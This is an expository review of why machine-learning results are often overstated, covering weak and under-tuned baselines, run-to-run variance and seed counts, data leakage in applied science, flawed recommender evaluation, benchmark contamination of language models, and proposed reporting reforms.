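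Sometimes a field keeps comparing new methods with a weak baseline. SMOTE, a 2002 method for datasets in which one class is rare, creates artificial examples between real ones. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, collected 1,511 published comparisons and found that the proposed methods beat SMOTE in 79.0% of those with a clear winner. Independent studies found that the gains shrink with a strong classifier and a tuned decision threshold. Most authors had tested their variants against plain SMOTE, and the survey found no evidence that the variants beat these simpler remedies. The survey covers 76 hand-picked papers, few of them recent, so the exact percentage matters less than the difference between the proposers' results and the independent ones.

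### Should a new method get more tuning?

Developers can object that equal tuning is unfair to new methods. People know from years of use which ranges to search for old methods, so 50 tries on an old method may achieve as much as 200 on a new one. Dodge and co-authors accept this and doubt that any simple rule makes a comparison fair.

The objection is right about equal budgets, but it doesn't justify neglecting the baseline. Accumulated experience helps only if the people running the old method have it, and the film-rating papers show that they often don't. Researchers can reasonably give their own method more tuning to show what it might do, but to claim that it beats the old method, they need to tune the old one until more tuning stops helping. Dodge and co-authors point out that a method that wins with the smaller budget has really won, but a method that wins with the larger budget may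 have won because of it.

When comparing methods, tuning them all the same way seems to matter more than tuning each one correctly. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately broke the rule against choosing settings by test score. This inflated the scores, but the ranking hardly changed as long as they did it for every model. They tested only small image and language tasks, and they don't recommend the practice.

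The compute that tuning requires is a more serious obstacle. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) lists nine things to tune in AdamW, the standard optimizer for large language models. Trying only three options for each would take 3⁹ = 19,683 training runs, far too many for a large model, so researchers reuse old settings. Many papers have claimed that a new optimizer trains language models up to twice as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that several of them had used AdamW with settings from the 2020 GPT-3 paper. On a small model, changing only the learning rate in those settings made AdamW itself up to twice as fast.

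Wen and colleagues avoided most of the computation by tuning all eleven optimizers, one hyperparameter at a time, on models of up to about half a billion weights, then extrapolating the best settings to a model of 1.2 billion. No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW, and the advantage fell to 1.1 times at the largest size. They also found that copying AdamW's settings can put a new optimizer at a disadvantage. Lion, a newer optimizer, worked best with a weight decay (a penalty on large weights) of about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW.

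So a fair test is practical, at least at this scale, and it doesn't always favour the old method. A follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), reports an optimizer that stays 20% to 30% faster than AdamW at 1.2 billion weights, and its lead grows with longer training. Poor tuning also doesn't fully explain weak baselines. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) had AI agents improve 20 published scientific models, ten of which their authors had already tuned. When the agents could only change hyperparameters, they recovered little of the improvement. On one benchmark of Mars images, they recovered less than a tenth, because most of the gain came from replacing the underlying network.

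For smaller tasks, the time and computing needed to build a strong baseline are no longer much of an excuse for using a weak one. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, took 36 prediction tasks from papers that proposed deep learning methods in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. They asked the language model Claude Opus 5 to write a baseline for each task that used no pretrained models or graphics processor and ran in at most 30 minutes. The typical result matched or beat the published method in 12 tasks. Across all tasks, the baselines typically covered 95.5% of the distance from a trivial guess to the published score.

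The baselines were not always simple, since 47 of the 157 working scripts used a deep learning library. For most tasks, the model could also see the published score to aim for, though not the test answers. On six tasks it closed less than half the gap to the published score, so some of the deep learning methods were clearly justified. But the other research teams could have run the same check before submitting their papers.

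## How much of a reported gain is chance?

Many reported gains are about as large as the difference between two runs of the same method, so chance alone could explain them. Tuning the baselines properly doesn't remove this problem, because one method can still have a luckier run even when both get the same tuning budget.

### What changes between two runs

A new random seed changes the initial weights and the data order, and often also the units that dropout switches off during training and any random alterations to the training images. The split into training and test data is one of many possible splits. The hyperparameter search is partly random too, so a second search usually ends on different settings. Even if researchers fix all of this, the hardware can add small differences.

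*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) measured how much chance affects results on five tasks, including classifying images and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. The team varied each source of chance 200 times while holding the others fixed. Results varied most when they drew a different sample of the data. Changing the initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance, about the same as changing the data order. The team also repeated the hyperparameter search 20 times with 200 trials each, and on average this added as much variance as the initial weights did.

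Measured accuracy depends so much on which examples are in the test set mainly because test sets are small. If a model is right with probability p on each of n test examples, the standard deviation of its measured accuracy is √(p(1−p)/n). At 90% accuracy, this is 0.95 percentage points with 1,000 test examples and 0.3 with 10,000. Bouthillier and colleagues found that this formula matched the variation they measured. When two methods are tested on the same examples, they share some of this variation because the hard cases are the same, but the test set can still happen to suit one of them better.

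Error bars mean little unless the paper explains what varied between runs. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), on models that process both images and text, is unusually open about this. It reports standard deviations over three seeds, but its appendix explains that the seed never reached the code that shuffles the data, so all three runs saw the same examples in the same order.

### Two identical methods

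Suppose two methods are equally good, and each one's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 point. If researchers run each method three times and compare the averages, the standard error of the difference is √(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 0.82 points, so a gap of 1 point is 1.22 standard errors. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gap at least that large, in either direction, appears about 22% of the time.

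| Runs of each method | Standard error of the difference | Chance of a gap of 1 point or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 48% |
| 3 | 0.82 | 22% |
| 5 | 0.63 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.45 | 2.5% |

Half of these gaps favour the new method, so with three runs per method it appears to win by a point or more on any one dataset about 11% of the time. Across ten independent datasets, the chance of at least one such win is 69%.

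Chance can also hide a real improvement. If the new method is truly 1 point better, it will still score lower in about 11% of comparisons that use three runs of each method. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 16 runs of each method. For an improvement of half a point, they need about 63.

### One algorithm that looked like two

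Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, is especially noisy because the program's early actions determine what it learns from next. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran an algorithm called TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. The two averages looked like the results of different algorithms, and a standard statistical test of the difference gave p = 0.0016.

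Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some splits will show a much larger difference than others, so the experiment shows that five runs can mislead but not how often they do. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, and their own paper did too. They also noted that some researchers ran more trials and reported only the best few.

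Language tasks had the same problem in a milder form. In 2016, Ma and Hovy published a system for finding names of people and places in text. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 91.21%, and they concluded that it was significantly better than a system by Lample and co-authors that had scored 90.94%. Reimers and Gurevych reran both systems with many random seeds in *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference* (2017).

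| System | Published F1 | Seeds | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Hovy | 91.21% | 86 | 89.99% | 90.64% | 91.00% |
| Lample and co-authors | 90.94% | 41 | 90.19% | 90.81% | 91.14% |

The ranking reversed, and Ma and Hovy's published score was higher than the score of any of the 86 reruns, so either they had a very lucky run or something besides the seed had changed.

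Reimers and Gurevych then trained 1,830 randomly chosen network configurations on five tasks, twice each with different seeds. On the name-finding task, the median difference between two runs of the same network was 0.38 points, more than the 0.27 points separating the two published systems. The largest difference was on another task, where one network scored 82.5% with one seed and 74.3% with another. Differences this large are rare, and random configurations may be less stable than well-tuned ones.

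Picking the best seed on validation data didn't help much. The run of Lample's system with the best validation score got 90.31% on the test set, while the second best got 91.00%. Fixing one seed for everybody would let others reproduce the result, but Reimers and Gurevych point out that nobody can justify choosing one seed over another.

### A hundred runs on Atari

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) examines results on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games in which a program gets only two to three hours of play per game. Most published results came from three or five runs. The team ran five well-known algorithms 100 times each, then repeatedly drew small sets of those runs to see what other researchers might have reported.

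The usual summary, the median score over the games, varied so much that some published figures were far from what the algorithm would get on average. Published results ranked the algorithm OTR above DER, but the larger experiment suggested that DER may be better. DER had also appeared worse than CURL, but CURL's scores were based on maximum scores during training, which gives higher results. Scored the same way, DER was far ahead of CURL's published result. More seeds would have reduced the errors due to chance, but not the error from scoring DER and CURL differently.

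With the median, the researchers needed about 25 runs to detect a 25% improvement reliably and about 100 to detect a 10% improvement. They recommend the interquartile mean instead, which pools the scores from all runs and games, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. Suppose the pooled scores, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is an average human, are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.8, 1 and 9.6. The mean is 1.5, mostly because of the 9.6. The median is 0.25 and would stay there if the 0.8 fell to 0.3. The interquartile mean is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.8)/4 = 0.35. It ignores the outlier but still uses half of the data, so it varies less than the median from one set of runs to another. But it also hides total failure on a few games, and the researchers found that the ranking of algorithms can depend on the summary used.

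Agarwal and colleagues also recommend reporting an interval instead of a single number. Their method, the stratified bootstrap, draws runs at random for each game separately, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the summary. It does this many times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Because the method pools all the games, it works reasonably well with ten runs per game, but with three the intervals are too narrow.

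On a set of robot-control tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were reported to improve on once chance variation in the scores was taken into account. On Procgen, a set of games, several algorithms published as improvements had only a 50% to 70% chance of beating the older algorithm on a randomly chosen game.

### How often does the new method win?

Bouthillier and colleagues propose a test based on the same idea. Researchers run methods A and B on k different data splits and count how often A scores higher:

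P(A > B) ≈ (number of splits on which A beats B) / k

They then calculate a 95% interval for this probability. They accept A as better if the bottom of the interval is above 0.5, which makes luck an unlikely explanation, and the top is above 0.75, so that the advantage could be large enough to matter. If the new method in the example of identical methods were instead truly 1 point better, it would win about 76% of single comparisons, so the 0.75 threshold corresponds to an improvement of roughly one standard deviation.

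The team simulated comparisons to see how often each rule gets the wrong answer.

| Rule | Accepts a method that is no better | Misses a real, worthwhile gain |
|---|---|---|
| One run each | about 10% | about 75% |
| Average of 50 runs, gap as large as a typical published one | under 5% | about 90% |
| Probability of outperforming | about 5% | about 30% |

The second rule does badly because it requires the same gap no matter how precise the averages are. The proposed rule is clearly better, but somewhat lenient. If A wins 34 of 50 comparisons, or 68%, the interval runs from about 55% to 81%, and A passes even though the best estimate is below 75%. Agarwal and colleagues prefer to report the size of the difference with its interval instead of using yes-or-no tests. That seems the better default for a results table, but a fixed rule is useful to someone who has to choose one method.

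### Language models

Training a language model from scratch seems fairly stable. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds each. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, and only two of the 50 runs were outliers. But models with similar scores often gave different answers. Their agreement by Cohen's kappa was about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is identical answers. On questions with four equally popular options, that would mean choosing the same answer about 62% of the time.

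*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured the variation in final loss for a model with 300 million weights. The standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed and 0.0082 when both did. These figures are practically indistinguishable because each is based on five models. They fit earlier findings that a small disturbance is enough to produce most of the variation. If so, the missing shuffle in *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* may have done little harm.

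Further training of an existing model can give different results with different random seeds. *Phantom Gains* (2026) tested methods for improving models by training them on their own output. With one seed, a method based on majority voting gained 20 problems out of 175 and lost 11. With two other seeds, it gained 19 and lost 29, then gained 18 and lost 24. A researcher who ran only the first seed would have reported an improvement. Another method in the same test, STaR, gained more problems than it lost with all three seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that retraining with new seeds moved the score about twice as much as the usual error bar, which accounts only for the limited number of test questions.

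Evaluation adds its own noise when the model works as an agent, because an early difference can change the steps it takes afterward. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran six combinations of model and settings in two agent programs, ten times each, on the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, even though the setup stayed the same. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose the most likely next word, didn't help.

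Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that reported gains of 2 to 3 points may be noise. The gap between the best and worst of ten runs overstates the difference between a typical pair. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is common in their results, two runs of the same agent would differ by at least 2 points about 35% of the time and by at least 3 points about 16% of the time. Differences this large are still far too common to accept such a gain from one run.

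### How many papers report the uncertainty?

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In medical imaging, *Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke et al., 2024) found confidence intervals in only one paper, 0.5% of its sample. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025), a later review of 347 papers, reports that unsupported claims to outperform other methods are common.

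These counts cover only two areas of machine learning. The exact ranking may also matter less in papers that introduce a benchmark than in papers that propose a method. A paper without intervals can still be right if its gain is large, as BERT's was in search.

### When one run costs too much to repeat

Agarwal and colleagues cite an estimate that five runs on the full set of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days of GPU time. Training the largest language models takes far more computation, so nobody will train one ten times to measure how much its results vary between runs.

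A single training run is enough for some claims. If a company wants to know which of two finished models to use, it doesn't matter that another seed might have produced a better one. The only uncertainty comes from the test, and researchers can estimate it without retraining either model, using the number of test questions and repeated evaluations. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends ways to do this. A claim that a new training method is better needs more training runs, because it is about models that nobody has trained yet.

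Where researchers can afford some repeats, they should change as much as possible between them. Repeating the whole procedure 100 times, including the hyperparameter search, took Bouthillier and colleagues 1,070 hours. Searching once and then varying everything else over 100 runs took 21 hours, about 51 times less. If v is the variance of one run and ρ is the average correlation between runs, the variance of an average of k runs is

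v/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρv

Adding runs shrinks the first term, but the second approaches ρv. Runs that share a data split and initial weights tend to score high or low together, so varying more of these factors between runs lowers ρ. When the team varied only the initial weights, as is common, even 100 runs were at best about as informative as two complete repeats. Varying everything except the hyperparameter search was much better and took no more compute, though on some tasks using a single search still limited the precision.

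Researchers who can't do even a second training run can get some idea of how much a benchmark score varies by chance from versions of the model saved late in training. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with a billion weights each, half with different initial weights and half with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between these models also tended to vary more between the last saved versions of a single model (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). On one set of science questions, accuracy varied by 1.7 points across the last 30 versions, so a smaller gain on that benchmark is weak evidence of improvement.

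Researchers can also measure noise on small models and assume that large ones behave similarly. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) offer some support in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, where they found that larger models trained with different seeds grew more alike late in training while smaller ones never did. But both outliers among the 50 PolyPythias runs were at the largest size, and both had sudden spikes in training loss. Tests on small models might miss that kind of failure.

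## How do data leakage and flawed metrics inflate results?

Data leakage occurs when a model or its designers have information during training that they would not have in real use. Leakage and flawed metrics usually distort a score in the same direction in every run, so rerunning the original code reproduces the published score, and repeating the experiment with new seeds does not reveal the problem.

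Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, call a finding reproducible only if the code and data are available and the analysis is correct. Under ACM's narrower definition, a paper with a leak could earn ACM's badge as long as another team got the same numbers. On their project page, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, they argue that under that kind of definition, even results with outright bugs count as reproducible. Their broader definition helps a reader decide whether to believe a paper, but it combines missing code and faulty analysis, which have different remedies.

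### Eight kinds of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan sort data leakage into eight types. The first four break the separation between training and test data, and the fifth concerns the model's inputs. In the last three, the test data differ from the cases the paper makes claims about.

| Kind of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | Researchers score a model on its own training examples |
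| Preprocessing all the data together | They copy rare cases to balance the data, then split it |
| Choosing inputs on all the data | They pick the genes that best separate patients, test patients included |
| Duplicates | The same record appears in both the training and test sets |
| Illegitimate inputs | A model predicts high blood pressure from whether the patient takes drugs for it |
| Data from the future | A model trains on 2015 data and predicts events of 2010 |
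| Related samples | Tissue images from one patient appear in both sets, but the claim is about new patients |
| Unrepresentative test set | An autism study leaves out the borderline cases, which are the hardest to diagnose |

Data leakage can affect almost every positive case in a test set. Suppose a study has ten patients with a rare disease and includes each of them ten times to balance the data. If the researchers then put a random 80% of the records into the training set, the chance that a sick patient's record in the test set has none of its nine other copies in the training set is about 0.2⁹, or one in two million. A model that merely memorises its training data would recognise practically every sick patient in the test set.

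The recommender-system mistakes reported in 2019 fit the same scheme. Choosing the number of epochs on the test set breaks the separation between training and test data, and SpectralCF's unusual published data split produced an unrepresentative test set.

### Predicting civil wars

Political scientists use facts such as a country's GDP and poverty rate to try to predict where civil war will break out. Several papers reported that complex models, such as random forests (which combine many decision trees), did far better than logistic regression, a decades-old method. Kapoor and Narayanan searched for such work and found 124 papers. Twelve of them focused on predicting civil war, tested their models on separate data and shared complete code and data.

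They found errors in four of the twelve papers, the only four that claimed complex models were better. All four had appeared in top-ten journals in political science or international relations. Correcting the errors eliminated the advantage in three papers and almost eliminated it in the fourth, by Wang. Wang's paper measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random case that ended in war than to a random case that did not. The gap in AUC between the complex models and logistic regression fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

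Three of the papers mishandled missing values. Muchlinski and co-authors filled them in for the training and test data together, while two other papers, one by Wang and one by Colaresi and Mahmood, misused a dataset whose missing values had already been filled in. Suppose a country's poverty rate is missing for a year in which war broke out. A program that fills in missing values from similar rows may use the war column to decide which rows are similar, and the poverty rate it fills in then contains information about whether war broke out. The fourth paper, by Kaufman and co-authors, used proxies for the outcome as model inputs.

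When Fregonara and colleagues chose every model's settings on the test set, the leak helped the models roughly equally and left their ranking largely intact. But in the civil-war papers, leaks helped complex models more, because they are better at picking up accidental patterns. Once the leaks were fixed, logistic regression caught up, even though political scientists had built those models to explain past wars, not to predict new ones.

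Nine of the twelve papers also gave no significance test or measure of uncertainty when they compared models. One of them, by Blair and Sambanis, had only 11 outbreaks of war in its test data. Its model had an AUC of 0.85, with a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.95, and was not significantly better than any of the four baselines Kapoor and Narayanan compared it with.

According to the project page, nobody could have caught the four papers' errors by reading the papers without the code. Leaks can also go unnoticed for years in prominent papers. The pair's AI Snake Oil newsletter post *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that had over 600 citations before anyone found its leak.

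### How many papers are affected?

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) gathered 22 reviews in which researchers had found errors in their own fields. All 22 reported leakage, and together they covered 17 fields and 294 affected papers. The project page now lists 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) still uses the figure of 648, but the table it comes from dates from May 2024.

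The pair call their 2023 count a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read the papers but not the code. The count is not a failure rate, but 20 of the 41 reviews on the page give both the number of papers examined and the number with errors. Together they found errors in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55%. The share ranged from 15% in one review of brain imaging to 100% in two small reviews. These reviews probably have the same selection bias as the retests of suspect subfields, so 55% is likely too high for science in general. One review of attempts to predict court decisions supplied 156 of the 648 affected papers.

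The count covers research that uses machine learning to study something else, such as genes or wars, and excludes research on machine learning methods. It also uses a broad definition of leakage that includes unrepresentative test sets, which earlier writers did not treat as leakage. As Kapoor and Narayanan say, a paper with a leak may still have reached a correct conclusion, and most of the reviews did not redo the analysis to find out.

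### Recommenders that learn from the future

Machine learning researchers make the same mistakes in their own tests. *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (Hidasi and Czapp, 2023) describes four mistakes that later papers copied from earlier ones when testing recommenders on past records instead of live users.

Data can leak when the split between training and test data ignores dates. In the leave-one-out split, researchers hide each user's last item and train on everything else. Suppose Ann stopped using a film site in 2015 and Ben continued until 2020. The model trains on Ben's choices up to 2020 and then has to guess Ann's last film from 2015. It can use information that no real system could have had in 2015, such as which films later became hits and which ones people came to watch together. On two shopping datasets, Hidasi and Czapp found that the steps from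 one item to the next in the test data had appeared in training more often with this split than with a split by date. This makes the test easier, probably more so for some methods than others.

The obvious remedy is to train on data from before a chosen date and test on data from after it. In *Time to Split*, Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues (2025) checked 75 papers on sequential recommenders from 2022 to 2024 and found that 77.3% used leave-one-out splits and 16% split by date. They then trained three well-known models on eight datasets, with over 100 settings for each model, and compared the rankings under different splits. The leave-one-out rankings had an average Kendall's correlation of 0.71 with those from the most realistic date-based test, which means the two ordered about one pair in seven differently.

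The damage was smaller among the best versions of each model, which ranked in much the same order under either split. But splitting by date left only 10% to 44% of users in the test set, compared with all of them under leave-one-out, and fewer users mean noisier scores.

Another flaw is testing sequential models on data that have no real sequence. The timestamp on a film or product rating shows when someone entered it, which may be long after they watched or bought the item. Some datasets record only the day, and in MovieLens 10M, 27% of events share a timestamp with another event by the same user. That dataset also comes sorted by film number, so when ratings share a timestamp, users who rated the same films in different orders end up with identical, artificial sequences.

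Hidasi and Czapp removed the part of GRU4Rec that reads the order of events and retuned what was left. Recall at 20 fell by 10% to 15% on three sets of shopping sessions, but by 3.6% on Amazon beauty products and 0.1% on Yelp reviews. On MovieLens 10M it fell by 25%, which they attribute to the dataset's artificial sequences. Researchers who use data with artificial sequences to show that a sequential model works may be measuring how well it learns the order in which the file was sorted.

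The pair also object to heavy filtering of the data, which is harmless only if authors limit their claims to the data that remain. For example, a paper that tests only users with more than 200 events supports claims only about established users.

### A hundred random items instead of the whole catalogue

An exact evaluation of a recommender ranks the hidden item against the whole catalogue. Many papers instead rank it against about 100 random items and report a "hit rate at 10" or "NDCG at 10" for that short list. The NCF paper did this, as did the original BERT4Rec paper, according to Petrov and Macdonald. Krichene and Rendle show in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation (Extended Abstract)*, the short version of a 2020 paper, that this can change which method scores best.

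In one example, a catalogue has 10,000 items and each of five users has one hidden item. Recommender A ranks the hidden item 100th for every user. Recommender B ranks the five hidden items 2nd, 212th, 743rd, 1,548th and 5,342nd. Only B places a hidden item in a user's top ten, so its exact recall at 10 is 0.2 and A's is 0.

Suppose each user's hidden item is ranked against 99 random items. If its rank among all n items is r, a random other item ranks above it with probability (r − 1)/(n − 1). For an item ranked 100th of 10,000, that is 99/9,999, or about 1%, so on average only about one of the 99 ranks above it, and it lands near the top of the short list.

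| True rank among 10,000 | Chance that one random item beats it | Chance of a top-ten place against 99 random items |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01% | 100% |
| 100 | 1% | 100% |
| 212 | 2% | 100% |
| 743 | 7% | 80% |
| 1,548 | 15% | 5% |
| 5,342 | 53% | 0% |

A's sampled recall at 10 is therefore 1.0, while B's is (1 + 1 + 0.80 + 0.05 + 0)/5 = 0.57, so the useless recommender scores much higher. Drawing new samples doesn't help, because the error is bias, not noise. In an experiment with real recommenders on MovieLens data, Krichene and Rendle found that sampling would have made the worst one look best.

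Testing a recommender against a small random sample of items inflates its scores because the sample contains few high-scoring items. Hidasi and Czapp calculate that an item ranked 1,490th out of 10,000 has more than a 90% chance of reaching the top 20 when it is ranked against only 100 random items. Sampling can also change which model looks better. On one shopping dataset, a model that was 8.1% ahead of another in recall at 20 on the full catalogue was 4.7% behind with 100 samples.

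Krichene and Rendle also tested corrections. The simplest scales the rank in the sample back up to the full catalogue:

estimated rank = 1 + (n − 1) × (sampled rank − 1)/m

where m is the number of random items. With 99 samples and 10,000 items, first place in the sample stays 1st, but second place becomes 102nd. A user then counts towards recall at 10 only if the hidden item beats all 99 rivals. In the example, the expected scores become 0.37 for A and 0.22 for B, which is closer to the truth but still the wrong order. On the real data the corrections picked the right order more often than uncorrected sampling, and the example is an extreme one. *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (2022) derives a better estimator, but also points out that 100 samples from 10,000 items give a resolution of only about 1%, or 100 places.

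Krichene and Rendle advise against sampling when it can be avoided, and it usually can be. For example, Hidasi and Czapp ranked a catalogue of 172,756 items 887,369 times in 205 seconds on one graphics processor.

The Google team that retested NCF, which included Krichene and Rendle, kept the original paper's sampled scoring, so the retest does not settle whether matrix factorisation or NeuMF ranks the whole catalogue better.

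Avoiding sampling does not guarantee a valid test. Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, compared ordinary offline rankings with rankings from much fuller feedback. For films, that feedback came from 51 MovieLens users who had said how much they wanted to see each title in a pool of recommendations. For short videos, it came from the KuaiRec dataset, which records how 1,411 users responded to nearly all of 3,327 videos.

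On the film data, ranking the full catalogue agreed best with the fuller feedback on long lists, with a Kendall correlation of 0.43 compared with 0.36 for 1,000 random items. Sampling popular items more often did slightly better on short lists and much worse on long ones. On KuaiRec, every design gave a negative correlation, from −0.17 to −0.59, so the offline test tended to rank worse models higher. The researchers warn that the KuaiRec data lack a time order and that treating viewing times as ratings may have handicapped some models. Still, a well-tuned baseline and a clean split aren't enough to make an offline score a reliable guide to what users want.

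### Test questions in the training data

Developers train language models on so much text that public test questions and their answers easily end up in it. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) checked for this leakage in four base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, any options and the reference answer, none of which had been in its input.

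Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a misspelling of "example" in one of them. It also reproduced 85.4% of the science questions in OpenBookQA and 80.1% of the school maths problems in GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%, 0% and 0.8% of them, respectively.

The team then marked every leaked item wrong and recalculated the average over 20 benchmarks.

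| Base model | Reported average | Leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last, but the adjustment is too harsh to show its real ability, because the model might have solved many leaked items anyway. Its GSM8K score drops from 91.21 to 17.21. Since 19.9% of the questions did not leak, it must have answered about 86% of those correctly (17.21/19.9), only a little below its overall score. Either the leak added little to the GSM8K score, or the model had also seen questions that the probe missed. The evidence of exposure is very strong, but how much it raised the score is unknown.

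Researchers can measure the effect of leakage directly by adding benchmark answers to the training data on purpose. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six whole benchmarks. The model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, against 42.5% for the same model trained on 15,000 clean examples. Training it on 1.2 million clean examples instead gave 61.2%, a larger gain than leakage produced.

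*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) introduced 2,048 new programming and database tasks in which a model had to pick one of four values and nothing in the task gave away the right one. One copy of each model learned the answers to half of the tasks, and another copy learned the answers to the other half. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, from a chance level of 25%. The gains were still 3.2 to 10.3 points when the tasks were reworded, so removing only exact copies of test questions from the training data may not remove the advantage. Because the answers were arbitrary, the experiment isolates the effect of memorization, and the gain may differ on tasks that a model can partly work out.

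OpenAI has stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks it published in 2024, because of contamination and faulty tests. In February 2026, its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended abandoning the benchmark. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. OpenAI also audited a subset that models often failed, making up 27.6% of the tasks, and found that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. Leaked answers raise scores and faulty tests lower them, so nobody can tell from a score alone whether it is too high or too low.

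## Which reforms have been proposed, and have they worked?

Authors now share far more code than they did a decade ago, but sharing was already rising before most conferences introduced rules about it. There is little evidence that comparisons between methods have become fairer. Most reforms concern what authors disclose, and few concern how much effort they put into their baselines, although weak baselines were the problem in most of the failed retests.

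### Credit for new methods that win

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, argue that reviewers highly value technical novelty. Authors therefore have a reason to emphasize a complicated new component even when their gains came from tuning or data preparation. Conference reviewers usually see a submission only once, and rejecting a paper with strong numbers and weak reasoning does not guarantee that anyone will fix it, so they may accept it. Lipton recalls that an experienced colleague advised him early in his doctorate to add equations to a paper. Raff later had less success reimplementing papers with more equations per page.

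"Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship" (2018) suggests that reviewers ask whether they would have accepted a paper if its authors had done a worse job. Suppose one group combines three tricks and reports a gain of two points. Another group tests the same tricks separately and finds that one produces the whole gain. The second group did more work and learned more, but its paper looks thinner because it has one idea and two negative results.

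People who find weak baselines get little credit. *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) describes a researcher who discovered that a paper had compared its new optimizer with a badly tuned standard one. He said the field would not value a publication about it, and he documented the finding only on Twitter.

Reviewers are also poorly placed to catch such problems. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of reviewers at NeurIPS 2019. Reviewers answered 5,298 times that the authors had provided code, but only 2,255 times (43%) that they had looked at it, and 1,315 times that it had helped. Running code takes much more work than looking at it. *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI*, a set of Stanford slides from 2026,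 lists several conferences that already use AI for some part of reviewing, but says that running a paper's numerical experiments has not scaled.

### What a believable comparison should report

The retests suggest four requirements.

- Strong simple baselines, tuned on the paper's own data. A new neural method may otherwise beat only older neural methods that never beat the simple ones.
- Equal tuning budgets, with the number of trials, the search ranges and the rule for picking the winner. Readers can't otherwise tell a better method from a longer search.
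- Code for the whole pipeline, including the data preparation, splits, baselines, tuning and scoring. SpectralCF's strange data split and MCRec's unusual NDCG formula were both outside the model itself.
- Several complete runs, with an interval and a note of what changed between them. A lucky run can otherwise pass for an advance.

Since 2020, researchers submitting to the main language-processing conferences have had to fill in the NLP Reproducibility Checklist. Its 19 items, listed in *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023), include the bounds of each hyperparameter, the number of search trials, how the final values were chosen, the data splits, and summary statistics such as error bars.

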